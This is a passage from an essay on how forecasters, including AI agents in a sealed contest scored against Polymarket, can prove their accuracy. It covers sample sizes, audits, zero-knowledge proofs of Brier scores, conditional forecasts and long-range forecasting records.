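3. At the deadline, the organizers' software records the midpoint between Polymarket's buying and selling prices for each question.
4. In the reveal phase, each agent publishes its probabilities and salt, and the program checks them against the hash.
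5. After the reveal deadline, anyone can tell the program to read the outcomes from the system that settles Polymarket's own bets, and it calculates the scores. Questions that are still unsettled do not count.

The seal stops agents from copying one another. The questions stay public, so everyone knows the market's forecast. Comparing agents with the market slightly disadvantages those that commit early, because market prices can reflect news until the deadline. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore designed their own agents to forecast in the last ten minutes.

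If an agent commits a forecast but never reveals it, the program has only a hash and cannot compute a score. The reveal phase ends before the program reads the outcomes, which limits the temptation to hide a bad round, although an agent could already suspect from a sharp market move that it was wrong. Commitments and reveals are both public, so readers can count the missing rounds and penalize them like any other unopened forecast.

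Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that nobody can report such a record selectively, which is true of a single agent's record. But an agent needs only a free cryptographic key to take part, so someone could enter a thousand agents and advertise the best, as with the 1,024 lists of answers.

For each question, the contest subtracts the agent's Brier score from the market's. If b is the market's probability and p the agent's, the difference is

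(b − x)² − (p − x)²

and its average over all questions is the Alpha Score, or the agent's edge over the market. Suppose an agent says 0.80 when the market says 0.60:

if the event happens: 0.4² − 0.2² = 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12

if it doesn't: 0.6² − 0.8² = 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28

The agent loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right, so its average score is positive only if such events happen more than 70 percent of the time, halfway between the two forecasts. If they happen 80 percent of the time, as it forecast, its expected edge is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.04. An agent that repeats the market's price scores zero, which gives no information about its skill.

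The paper also ranks five well-known AI models, but the ranking is not evidence about them, because Nechepurenko and Shuvalov state in their limitations section that the scores come from a simulation in which five invented agents stand in for the models. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a live evaluation from January to April 2026 and present the scores as data from the blockchain. In the abstract of their revised version of May 2026, they also call it a simulation and promise live results in a future revision, which does not seem to have appeared. The simulation does not affect their calculation of how many forecasts such a contest needs, which follows from the scoring rule and some stated assumptions.

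### Seven forecasts a year

Luck moves the average edge up and down, and the question is how many forecasts it takes for skill to stand out. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov derive the formula

n ≥ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)² / α²

where α is the true edge and q the chance that the events happen. The two constants set the strictness of the test. A forecaster with no edge should pass it only 5 percent of the time, and one with the edge α should pass it 80 percent of the time. If events are as likely as not and the forecaster typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points, an edge of 0.02 requires

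n ≥ 6.185 × 0.0225 / 0.0004 ≈ 348

forecasts, or about 50 rounds of seven. Halving the edge makes the number four times as large, because α is squared.

A strategist who seals seven forecasts a year is in a much worse position than an agent that makes seven a round:

| True edge over the market | Forecasts needed | Years at seven a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 348 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 199 |

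A forecaster who differs from the market by 15 points cannot easily get an edge larger than about 0.02. If her probabilities are exactly right, her expected edge is the square of the gap, 0.15² = 0.0225. The first row of the table therefore describes an unusual forecaster, who is right about the direction of the market's mistakes but underestimates their size.

Larger disagreements with the market reduce the number of forecasts needed. A strategist who differs from the market by 30 points, and whose probabilities are exactly right, has an edge of 0.09 and needs only about 69 forecasts, or ten years' worth. Busy markets are seldom that wrong, but a market on an obscure strategy question could be, since only a handful of people may be forecasting it.

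A shorter record still carries some information. After ten years and 70 forecasts, a strategist with an edge of 0.02 would have about a 30 percent chance of passing the test, compared with 5 percent for one with no edge. A pass would therefore be some evidence of skill, since it is about six times as likely with that edge as without it. A failure would mean little, because most strategists with that edge would fail too.

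It also takes far fewer forecasts to show that someone is better than a coin. If she is right 80 percent of the time on questions where a guesser is right half the time, about 16 forecasts will typically favor skill over guessing by 20 to 1, and she can seal those in a little over two years. An audience can therefore find out fairly soon whether she understands the subject at all, but it takes much longer to find out whether she is more accurate than the public forecasts, which are free to read.

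She can shorten the wait by sealing more forecasts. Scott Alexander, who makes over a hundred predictions a year, would reach 350 in under four years. Sports forecasts can accumulate even faster. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four AI models forecast all 104 matches in less than six weeks, with a bookmaker for comparison. At seven forecasts a year, the strategist would need almost 15 years to make as many. Each match also had a clear result, which few questions about strategy have.

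### Correlated questions and long horizons

The figure of 350 assumes that the questions are independent, and a strategist's questions rarely are. If she expects AI progress to speed up, she might make seven forecasts based on that expectation, including higher spending on chips, more layoffs among programmers and a new law. If progress does speed up, most of the seven will probably come true together, and her record will look better than one correct judgment justifies.

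Suppose that the scores of any two forecasts from the same year have a correlation of 0.3, and that different years are independent. Seven forecasts are then worth

7 / (1 + 6 × 0.3) = 2.5

independent ones. To match 350 independent forecasts she would need 980, which would take her 140 years. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov acknowledge the problem for rounds with several questions about one election, and suggest methods that treat related questions as a group when estimating the role of luck. These methods keep an audience from being overconfident, but they can't add information that the questions don't contain. The strategist can add some by choosing questions that depend on different causes, even if a few of them are less interesting to her.

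Distant deadlines make this worse. If each forecast takes five years to resolve, the strategist waits that long for her first score. Forecasts sealed in neighboring years also cover mostly the same events, so they are no longer independent. Sealing a new probability every year for one event in 2040 does not help much, because all fourteen forecasts share a single outcome. The baseline also gets weaker, since traders have little reason to tie up money until 2040 to correct a small pricing error.

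The early forecasts in a fifty-year record are poor evidence of the forecaster's skill by the time the record is complete. Someone who understood AI well in 2026 may not understand it in 2050, and an average score over both periods cannot show when her forecasts stopped being reliable.

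## Scoring forecasts that are never published

All the scoring so far has required the text of the forecast. But some forecasts have to stay secret even after the event, perhaps because the question alone would tell an attacker what to try. The forecaster can still publish a score, but outsiders can't recompute it. How much they have to take on trust depends on who or what vouches for it:

| What vouches for the score | What outsiders have to trust |
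|---|---|
| The organization's own staff | That they included every forecast, judged the outcomes fairly and did the sums correctly |
| An auditor who reads the texts | The auditor's honesty, competence and discretion, and that the organization has no second list |
| A cryptographic proof | Whoever supplied the outcomes, and that the forecaster has no second list |

### Canadian intelligence reports

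Intelligence agencies routinely make secret forecasts, but most don't track their accuracy, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). One exception was the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. Its analysts put a number out of ten beside most of their forecasts, such as a 1 for "very unlikely", but these numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports.

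*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) covers 3,881 judgments that 15 of these analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. Of the judgments, 2,315 were plain forecasts, and the rest explained events or began with an "if". The analysts had given numerical probabilities for 1,943 of the forecasts, and 1,562 of those had a clear outcome. Mandel and Barnes removed another 48, mostly the work of teams, which left 1,514. Two experts from outside the division each judged the outcomes of a separate set of forecasts. As a check, both also judged the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90 percent of them.

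The forecasts were very accurate. About 94 percent were on the right side of 50 percent, and the average Brier score (the squared gap between probability and outcome) was 0.074. Murphy's three components of that score were 0.240 for uncertainty, 0.016 for calibration error and 0.182 for resolution. The analysts' main fault was giving probabilities too close to 50 percent. Making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing every 75 percent to 90 and every 25 percent to 10, reduced the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Mandel and Barnes chose these changes using the same forecasts, so they would probably help less with new ones.

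The exclusions could have made the record look better than it was, since a vague forecast is easy to drop after it fails. Mandel and Barnes therefore put the excluded forecasts back in. The average score rose to 0.090 when they gave ambiguous outcomes partial credit, and to 0.097 when they treated words such as "could" and "might" as 50 percent, both of which are still good scores.

It is harder to tell whether the questions were easy. The uncertainty figure of 0.240 shows only that events happened about 40 or 60 percent of the time. If half the questions asked whether the sun would rise tomorrow and half asked whether it would fail to rise, the uncertainty figure would be 0.25, and anyone could get a perfect score. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, looked for signs of easy questions in another 3,622 forecasts, of which they could score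 2,013. Forecasts that the reports highlighted as key judgments were as accurate as the rest, and near-certain forecasts separated events from non-events less well than the others. These results are some evidence that the questions weren't easy, but they compare the analysts only with themselves. Nobody outside could attempt the same questions, so we can't tell whether a well-informed newspaper reader would have done as well.

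### The US intelligence community's prediction market

In 2010, the United States intelligence community opened a prediction market on a classified network, where employees traded in points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts before the funding ran out in 2020. Meanwhile, an intelligence research agency paid teams of academics to compete to find the best way of combining forecasts from the public. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won.

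*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) re-examines the study behind the popular claim that "superforecasters", the project's most accurate volunteers, beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30 percent. It reports that the study, by Goldstein and colleagues, found a weaker result. The project's best formula for combining forecasts did beat the analysts' classified market, but it used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. The researchers also picked the formula after seeing the results, though they said that several others did almost as well. When the volunteers traded on their own market, they did about as well as the analysts. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse.

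So the comparison mostly shows that a good formula beats a thinly traded market, and is weak evidence about whether secrets help. It is also unclear whose judgment the classified market measured. One commenter on the review pointed out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the ruble. The same commenter says that the comparison first became public through a leak to a newspaper columnist and that much of the information about the market's performance is still classified, so the people who spread the impressive figure for years had little chance to check it.

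Outsiders can check much more if an organization releases the score of each forecast, even without the text. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is ...*, Mandel (2019) reanalyzed data that Stastny and Lehner had released with their study of the same market. Stastny and Lehner had concluded that the market was more accurate than traditional reports. The reports contained no numbers, so five analysts read them and estimated the probability each one implied. The analysts also gave their own forecasts before and after reading.

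| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Probability that readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own view after reading the report | 0.150 |

The market was clearly more accurate than the probabilities readers inferred from the reports, but not clearly more accurate than the readers' own forecasts. Readers who forecast more accurately also tended to infer more accurate probabilities from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. In Mandel's view, the study had in effect compared the market with five readers. The two averages in the headline result were not enough to show this.

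The market also had few users. One of the 25 national security professionals interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited it only 10 to 20 times. About half of the interviewees blamed ignorance of how accurate such forecasts could be, and slightly more blamed office politics or decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities. Only 8 percent mentioned the lack of visible reasoning, but all the interviewees knew the forecasting programs well, and newcomers might be warier.

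### Open Philanthropy's grant forecasts

Private organizations can publish totals too. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016 to find out how good the predictions behind its grants were (*Internal Forecasts*). A typical forecast gives a 70 percent chance that a charity will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), the organization reported on the 2,850 forecasts it had made by March 2022.

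The average Brier score was 0.217, against 0.250 for someone who always says 50 percent. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, but their resolution was only 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, perhaps because staff made most of them in seconds or minutes. According to the review, forecasts above 90 percent showed signs of overconfidence. Only slightly more than half of those events happened, but there were just eight such forecasts.

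Prieto acknowledges two weaknesses. First, the person who made a forecast usually also decided whether it had come true, because they were the one in touch with the charity. Some forecasts were about what the forecaster's own organization would do, such as an 80 percent chance that "we will want to renew" a grant. Second, of the 1,345 forecasts whose dates had passed, only 743 had been judged true or false. Another 115 were labeled "not assessed", and 487 were overdue, often because staff were waiting until the grant came up for renewal.

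The overdue forecasts could change the result. If they averaged 0.30, the combined score would be

(743 × 0.217 + 487 × 0.30) / 1,230 ≈ 0.250

and the whole advantage over always saying 50 percent would disappear. There is no particular reason to expect this, and an organization that wanted to impress people would hardly have published 0.217. But outsiders can do the calculation only because Prieto gave the number of missing verdicts, which every published total should include.

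The Canadian analysts and the American grantmakers answered different questions, so their scores of 0.074 and 0.217 don't show that the analysts forecast three times as well. Outsiders have seen at most a few of either group's questions.

### What an auditor needs to see

An organization that wants more trust than this can bring in an auditor, a vetted outsider who reads the secret texts and publishes only the findings. A custodian just has to keep a text safe, but an auditor has to understand it well enough to judge it. The auditor needs:

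- the public ledger of commitments, including entries that the forecaster amended, withdrew or left overdue;
- the text and salt behind each entry, to check against the hash and its timestamp;
- the resolution criteria and the baseline, which should be inside the sealed file;
- the evidence for each outcome, above all for those that the forecaster called ambiguous.

The hashes are useful even if the forecasts are never published. Outsiders can count the hashes, so the auditor has to account for every entry in the audit report, and a second auditor can confirm years later that the texts haven't changed.

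The auditor doesn't have to judge every outcome again. Suppose a forecaster has misjudged 20 of 200 outcomes in her own favor. An auditor who rechecks 30 outcomes chosen at random has about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. The auditor must choose the sample, since the forecaster would pick the 30 she could best defend.

Even a good auditor can leak confidential material. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) retells a story about the poet Goethe, who wanted to find out how much a publisher would pay for one of his works. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher to make an offer. The lawyer told the publisher the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that. A dangerous text about AI strategy might be worth far more to the wrong reader than Goethe's price was to the publisher. Giving the auditor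 only the forecasts and the evidence for the outcomes, and keeping the reasoning in its separate file, reduces what the auditor can leak.

Even an honest audit of a complete list can flatter the forecaster, because she chose the questions. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that an average Brier score depends on which events people forecast, and that people favor events they find easy to predict. Suppose she makes ten forecasts on hard questions and averages 0.20. She then adds 30 questions on which anyone sensible would say 97 percent. If those probabilities are right, each adds 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0291 on average, and her overall score becomes

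(10 × 0.20 + 30 × 0.0291) / 40 ≈ 0.072

This is about the same as the Canadian analysts' score, though she has not improved on the questions that matter. The auditor can correct for the padding by reporting the forecaster's edge over a baseline, since the baseline would also assign 97 percent to the easy questions. Those questions then add nothing to her total edge but dilute her average, so padding would hurt her.

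When there is no baseline, someone else should choose some of the questions. Mandel notes that managers usually assign or help to shape the topics of intelligence reports, whereas traders on the market picked their own. A foundation that relies on a strategist could give her five questions a year and ask the auditor to score those separately. *An IRT forecasting model* adjusts for difficulty statistically, by estimating the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster together. But that requires several people to answer overlapping questions, and a strategist making confidential forecasts usually works alone.

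Vague wording is a problem for auditors too. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* describes a method for scoring imprecise verbal forecasts, but the five readers in the market study show how easily a reader's own opinion affects how they interpret a forecast. Forecasters writing for a future auditor should use numbers.

### Proving a score without opening the forecasts

Canetti and colleagues show how a seller can commit to a secret price, and later prove that an offer was too low, without revealing the price or confiding in anyone, so Goethe would not have needed his lawyer. Their general method, called a commit-then-prove scheme, uses zero-knowledge proofs, as Google's team did to show that its secret design existed. They apply it to auctions and contracts, but it works for any statement about the hidden text that a computer can check. That includes a statement about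 a forecast's Brier score, because the score is calculated with simple arithmetic.

The simplest case is a forecaster who publishes her questions and hides only her probabilities:

1. Everyone uses the same public random string, which the forecaster must not choose herself.
2. She writes down a probability for each question, runs the scheme's "commit" program on the list, and publishes the token that it produces.
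3. When the questions resolve, everyone can see the outcomes.
4. She works out her score and runs the "prove" program, which turns her working into a proof that doesn't reveal the probabilities.
5. Anyone can run the "verify" program on the token, the outcomes, the claimed score and the proof. If the score is wrong, the check will almost certainly fail.

Suppose she hides the probabilities 80, 30 and 60 percent, and the first and third events happen. In whole percentages, the squared gaps are 20² = 400, 30² = 900 and 40² = 1,600, which add up to 2,900. She proves this statement about her hidden numbers a, b and c:

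(100 − a)² + b² + (100 − c)² = 2,900

Dividing by 3 × 100² gives an average Brier score of about 0.097.

It is possible to prove something about numbers that stay hidden. Canetti and colleagues give a simple version for prices, in which the seller writes the price in binary and commits to each digit separately. For each digit she publishes a token, which is the remainder when a power of one of two public numbers, g for a 0 or h for a 1, is divided by a large prime. She keeps the exponent secret. For example, if the prime is 23, g = 2 and h = 3, the token 9 could stand for a 0, because 2⁵ = 32 leaves remainder 9, or for a 1, because 3² = 9, and a reader can't tell which. With a prime hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find both exponents for one token, so the seller knows only the one she used and can't change the digit.

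She can also show that she knows an exponent without revealing it. To do this for the exponent 5 behind the token 9, she picks a random number, say 7, and publishes the remainder of 2⁷, which is 13. A reader replies with a random challenge, say 2. She answers with 7 + 2 × 5 = 17, which becomes 6 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here. The reader checks that two remainders agree:

2⁶ = 64, which leaves 18

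13 × 9² = 1,053, which also leaves 18

The random 7 hides the 5. With large numbers, a bluffer could prepare an answer to one challenge but would almost never guess which one the reader will send. This short test reveals that the digit is 0, but longer tests can hide even that, and other tests can check whole calculations. In the full scheme, she publishes a proof once, and nobody has to send her a challenge.

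The mathematics already exists. Canetti and colleagues derive their general theorem from earlier results in cryptography and say a smartwatch could run their simple pricing examples. Someone would still have to write the scoring software, and independent experts would have to check it. Most people would have to trust those experts, as they do with the encryption in a web browser.

Secret questions are much harder, because the proof needs the outcomes. If the forecaster supplies them privately, she can enter whichever outcomes suit her, and the proof will show only that she added up correctly. In principle, she could restrict herself to questions that a program can settle from a public table, such as whether the number in a certain row exceeds 20. The proof could then use the whole table without revealing which row she meant. Another possibility is for an auditor to read the questions and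 sign the outcomes, and for the proof to include a check of the signatures. The auditor would have to know the secret questions, but would no longer have to see her probabilities. Some questions also need more precise wording, since a program can't decide whether an attack was "serious" unless the forecaster has defined the word in numbers. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for laws, since a proof can't cover a rule that nobody can state precisely, or a judgment about its spirit.

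A proof can show that a committed list holds exactly ten forecasts, but it can't rule out a second list, so the forecaster still needs a public ledger.

### What a published average gives away

Even a perfectly private proof gives away the score, and a series of scores can expose a single forecast. Suppose a forecaster reports an average of 0.200 after nine forecasts and 0.184 after ten. A reader multiplies and subtracts:

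10 × 0.184 − 9 × 0.200 = 1.84 − 1.80 = 0.04

The tenth forecast scored 0.04, so it was 0.2 away from the outcome. A reader who knows whether the event happened can work out the forecast, which was 80 percent if it did and 20 percent if it didn't.

Rounding offers some protection. If both averages are rounded to three decimal places, the tenth forecast could have been anything from 78 to 82 percent. If she publishes only 0.20 and 0.18, it could have been anything from 70 to 100 percent. But rounding makes the record less informative, since an edge over the market may be only 0.02.

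It is better to report in batches. She could publish 0.184 for the first ten forecasts and then nothing until the next ten have resolved. If the average for all twenty is 0.170, a reader can work out that the second ten scored

20 × 0.170 − 10 × 0.184 = 1.56

in total, or 0.156 on average, but many different sets of ten forecasts would give that result.

A batch's average score can still reveal individual forecasts, especially when the score is very good. If ten forecasts average 0.005, she must have given at least 78 percent to the correct answer every time. Someone who knows the average and nine of the forecasts can also work out the tenth. So if she opens nine and keeps the tenth secret because it is dangerous, she can't safely publish an average for all ten. She should put forecasts that will never be opened in separate batches. Breaking the results down by subject carries the same risk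 if a subject contains only one forecast.

With a cryptographic proof, a forecaster can reveal less than her average score. She might prove only that a batch of forecasts scored below 0.200, or that it beat the market's score on the same questions. Readers then have much less information for working out individual scores by subtraction.

She should fix the batch size when she seals the forecasts. Otherwise, she could close a batch early to keep out a bad result. At seven forecasts a year, a batch of ten takes about 17 months to fill, so her audience will wait that long for each new score.

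## Whether a good sealed record shows good strategic judgment

Suppose that by the end of 2036 the analyst who advised the foundation on hospital repairs has sealed 70 forecasts, opened every one on time and beaten the market's average score. She now tells the foundation to spend half its money on persuading governments to pause one line of AI research. Her reasons are too dangerous to publish, so she asks the foundation to go by her record. To get from the record to the advice, the foundation needs six premises:

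1. The forecasts are authentic, dated and complete.
2. They beat a fair baseline.
3. The score reflects skill and not luck.
4. Her hidden reasoning produced the forecasts.
5. Her skill carries over to the question of the pause.
6. The action she recommends is therefore good.

A public ledger and an auditor can establish the first two, so we can treat them as true. If the foundation is 80 percent sure of each of the other four, given the ones before it, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The advice could still be good if the argument fails, but the foundation would need evidence other than her record to know that.

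### Skill, luck and the one history that happened

If the analyst's 70 forecasts pass a strict statistical test for an edge over the market, the probability that the analyst is skilled still depends on how rare such skill is. Suppose one strategist in ten has an edge of 0.02. Out of 1,000 strategists, about 30 of the 100 skilled ones would pass, and so would about 45 of the 900 others. A strategist who passes is then somewhat more likely to have been lucky than skilled.

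A single dramatic success is even weaker evidence. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment, because people who often predict extremes will eventually get one right. Professional forecasts in a *Wall Street Journal* survey fitted this pattern. A complete record protects the foundation from this mistake only if the foundation looks at average accuracy and not just the famous success.

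Luck also affects scores because history happens only once. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. On average, the experts gave Iran a 52 percent chance of doing so within 25 years, but it had not done so by 2022. They gave Saudi Arabia 6 percent, while the other forecasters gave it 14. In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock's team admit that nobody knows how close Iran came. They write that an Iranian bomb alone would not have erased the experts' lead, but that the lead would have vanished fast if the bomb had set off a chain of proliferation in the Arab world. If Saudi Arabia had followed Iran, a forecast of 6 percent would have scored 0.94², or 0.88, close to the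 worst possible score of 1.

The analyst can fairly reply that every record, including a surgeon's, comes from the one history we have. But a near miss matters less in a record that covers unrelated subjects.

### The same forecast for opposite reasons

Two strategists, Ana and Ben, each seal a forecast giving an 80 percent chance that their country will pass no law to license AI developers by the end of 2027. Ana expects AI to advance too fast for legislators to keep up. Ben expects it to stall and legislators to lose interest. No law passes, and they both score 0.04. Ana now wants the foundation to spend its AI safety money within three years, while Ben wants it to spread the money over thirty. The outcome doesn't favor either explanation, because Ana and Ben gave it the same probability, which makes the likelihood ratio 0.8 / 0.8 = 1.

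Explanations that lead to different advice will usually also imply different predictions about observable events. Suppose Ana gives a 70 percent chance that AI models will complete month-long software tasks by the end of 2028, and Ben gives 20 percent. If it happens, the result favors Ana's view by 3.5 to 1, and if it doesn't, the result favors Ben's by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. A strategist who wants credit for her reasoning should therefore seal forecasts that her rivals would dispute, even if she is less sure of them.

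The hidden reasoning may also have had no effect on the forecasts. Someone with a secret theory of AI progress could ignore it when forecasting and extend last year's trend, or copy a well-informed friend. Loxyn, the company behind Gracia's sealed bets, can at least freeze its secret program and run it again, which nobody can do with a person's judgment.

If the analyst seals her reasoning along with her forecasts, she can't invent an argument later to fit the results. Reviewers who are allowed to read the reasoning early can test it by reading it with her probabilities removed and writing down what they would forecast from it. If their numbers are far from hers, something other than the written argument produced her forecasts. If the numbers match, the argument was enough to produce them, though she may still have picked her numbers by instinct and written the argument afterward.

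Even reasoning that did produce the forecast can contain errors that the outcome hides. Suppose the analyst expects 24 attacks on hospitals next year because she thinks 12 gangs will each carry out two. In fact, six gangs each carry out four, so her total is right. But if the foundation asks how many attacks it would prevent by helping the police break up one gang, she will say two when the answer is four. People who read her argument after the event may well miss the mistake because they already know the total was right, whereas someone who read it beforehand could have checked how many gangs there were.

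### Forecasts about actions nobody took

Choosing a strategy means comparing what would happen under different actions, and most forecasts don't make that comparison. Tetlock and colleagues accept this criticism of their field. A policymaker may be interested to hear that Iran has a 30 percent chance of going nuclear this year, but would find it far more useful to know how lighter sanctions or an ultimatum would change that figure.

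A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if someone takes a stated action. The analyst could have sealed two about hospital repairs:

- If the foundation pays for repairs, there is a 20 percent chance that attacks will make at least 20 hospitals cancel operations.
- If it doesn't pay, the chance is 60 percent.

Suppose the foundation pays and the number stays below 20. Her first forecast scores 0.04. Her second never resolves, so her score would be the same whether she had written 95 percent or 20 percent for it. But the case for paying depends on the difference between the two forecasts.

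A forecaster can even improve her score by giving bad advice. Suppose the foundation will fund whichever of two projects she rates more likely to succeed, and she believes project A has a 50 percent chance and project B has a 5 percent chance. If she says so, the foundation funds A, and her expected Brier score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If she claims that A has no chance, the foundation funds B, and her expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. She scores much better by persuading the foundation to fund a project that will almost certainly fail, and nobody tests her claim about A because A isn't funded.

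*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) says the problem arises because only one decision will be made, so only one of the conditional forecasts can be checked. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm's proof that if the client always picks the top-rated action, no scoring rule that treats all actions alike can fully solve the problem.

### Drawing lots for some decisions

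The foundation can solve the incentive problem by leaving part of the decision to chance. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) states a theorem, proved by Chen and colleagues in 2011, that a market used to guide a decision strictly rewards honest forecasts only if every possible action has some chance of being chosen.

Suppose the foundation funds the project she rates higher 90 percent of the time and the other one 10 percent of the time. It then divides her Brier score by the chance that it had of picking the project it funded. If she is honest, she expects

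0.9 × (0.25 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.0475 / 0.1) = 0.2975

If she claims that A has no chance, the foundation usually funds B. But when it draws A, her expected Brier score is 0.5, because A succeeds half the time:

0.9 × (0.0475 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.5 / 0.1) = 0.5475

She now has a better expected score if she is honest, because the chances cancel out and her expected total is the same as if the foundation had funded and scored both projects. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the same effect for markets.

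The drawback is that the foundation backs the worse project one time in ten. It could reduce this to one time in a hundred, but then it would multiply her score by 100 whenever it drew the unlikely project, and her record would mostly reflect luck. Drawing lots is also unacceptable for some decisions, such as whether to pause AI research, but it works better for choices that come in large numbers. If the foundation can repair only 20 of 40 hospitals this year, it can choose them by lot and compare them with the other 20. An adviser who correctly predicts the difference has shown that she understands what repairs do, at least for individual hospitals.

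Sealing can provide a similar incentive without a lottery. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* models several people who report at the same time without seeing one another's reports, so none of them knows which action the combined forecast will rank highest. Under certain conditions, each of them does best by being honest about every action, even if the client always follows the combined forecast. A panel of strategists who sealed their conditional forecasts and opened them together could have the same reason to be honest, but nobody would find out whether they were right about the action not taken.

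### When "if it happens" differs from "if we do it"

An honest conditional forecast can still mislead, because what people expect if an action occurs may differ from what the action would cause. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight makes this argument against futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal to base decisions on conditional prediction markets. For example, traders might expect Tesla's share price to be lower if the board fires Elon Musk, even if they think his replacement would be slightly better. They may reason that the chair would fire him only if she hated him, and that she might then also damage the company to destroy his wealth.

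Dynomight also gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. People bet on heads for each coin, and when betting closes, the organizer flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other. A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a bet on B is worth more if bettors may find out before the close which kind of coin B is. If B always lands heads, the bet wins, and if it always lands tails, bettors get their money back. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the nature of coin B a day before the close. According to a Dynomight passage quoted in Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, bettors had priced B far above A before the reveal.

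Hanson replies that the bias appears only when new information arrives after people set a price and before someone decides. He recommends letting insiders trade and announcing the time of the decision just before making it, so that traders need not fear later news. Random decisions also remove the bias.

This is a good answer for a market that can run just before a decision, but sealing a forecast months ahead leaves time for news to affect the decision. Suppose the analyst seals her conditional forecasts in January, and the foundation will pay for repairs in June only if there is a wave of attacks in May. Her forecast for "if the foundation pays" then mostly covers bad years, and may be higher than her forecast for "if it doesn't pay", even though repairs prevent attacks. She can avoid this by conditioning on a decision that the foundation makes within a week of sealing, or one it makes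 by lottery.

### Forecasting 25 years ahead

A pause in AI research could have effects for decades, and there is little good evidence about how accurate forecasts that far ahead are. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that this is because many old forecasts are too vague to score, and the information needed to check others may be secret or no longer available. Tetlock's study is useful because its questions were fairly precise from the start.

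The study had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who made forecasts for five, ten and 25 years ahead. Both groups judged which of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare that they had nuclear weapons and test one. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and breakaway regions. Tetlock's team counted forecasters as experts on a subject if it had been a substantial part of their professional work.

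| Subject | Experts' average Brier score | Other forecasters' average |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and breakaway regions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The experts were clearly better at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, and their lead grew with the length of the forecast. In pairs of 25-year forecasts, one about a country that went nuclear and one about a country that didn't, the experts gave the higher probability to the country that went nuclear about 97 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for the others. Expertise made no significant difference to forecasts about borders, even though they also change slowly and are part of world politics.

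The study was small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its faults. Forecasters worked quickly, and a scale with steps of ten percentage points led them to answer zero 65 percent of the time. The results are also based on very few events. In their reply, Tetlock's team calculate that a decision maker who acted whenever an expert's five-year probability reached 30 percent would have caught 82 percent of the cases of proliferation, with a false alarm rate of 4 percent. But Pakistan was the only country to declare itself a nuclear power within five years of a forecast about it, so the 82 percent seems to mean that nine of the 11 experts in 1997 had given Pakistan a probability of at least 30 percent.

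One of the commentators, the political scientist Daniel Treisman, suggested that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular but not obvious. To build a nuclear bomb, a country needs certain technology and a motive, whereas borders change for many local reasons. AI strategy includes both kinds of question. An expert can learn what limits the supply of chips, but has few precedents for predicting how governments would react to a proposed pause.

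The analyst's strongest evidence would be accurate forecasts on many subjects, like those of the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters. Even then, the foundation should check which of her 70 forecasts resemble its own question. If 60 were about chips and she did no better than the market on the ten about governments, her average is a poor guide to how well she would judge the pause.

The foundation can also check now whether her long-range forecasts are consistent with one another. Suppose she gives a 10 percent chance of a certain disaster in the next five years and expects the risk to stay constant. Over 25 years the chance should be

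1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

If she says 15 percent, she has either misjudged how risk adds up or expects the danger to fall, and she should say which. Checking whether forecasts are consistent takes minutes, while waiting to see whether they come true takes decades, but consistent forecasts can still all be wrong.

### From accurate forecasts to good actions

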